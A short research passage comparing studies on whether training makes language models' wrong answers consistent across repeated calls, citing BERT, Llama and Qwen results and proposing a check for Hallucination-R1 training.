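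There is indirect evidence for each possibility. Elazar and colleagues showed with BERT that rewarding only agreement in training can make answers consistent while accuracy collapses, so wrong answers can certainly stop changing. By contrast, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the benchmarks, repeated their two-call check, and found that wrong answers changed almost as often as before. The share of wrong answers that changed went from 46% to 45%, and the share of right answers that changed fell from 12% to 10%. A rule based on token entropy became almost useless on the fine-tuned models. But the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions and did not reward agreement.

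Training that combines correct answers with varied wordings, as in *Hallucination-R1*, lies somewhere between these two cases. The researchers could find out where without any new training by comparing the wrong answers Qwen gave to different wordings of the same question before and after the training.
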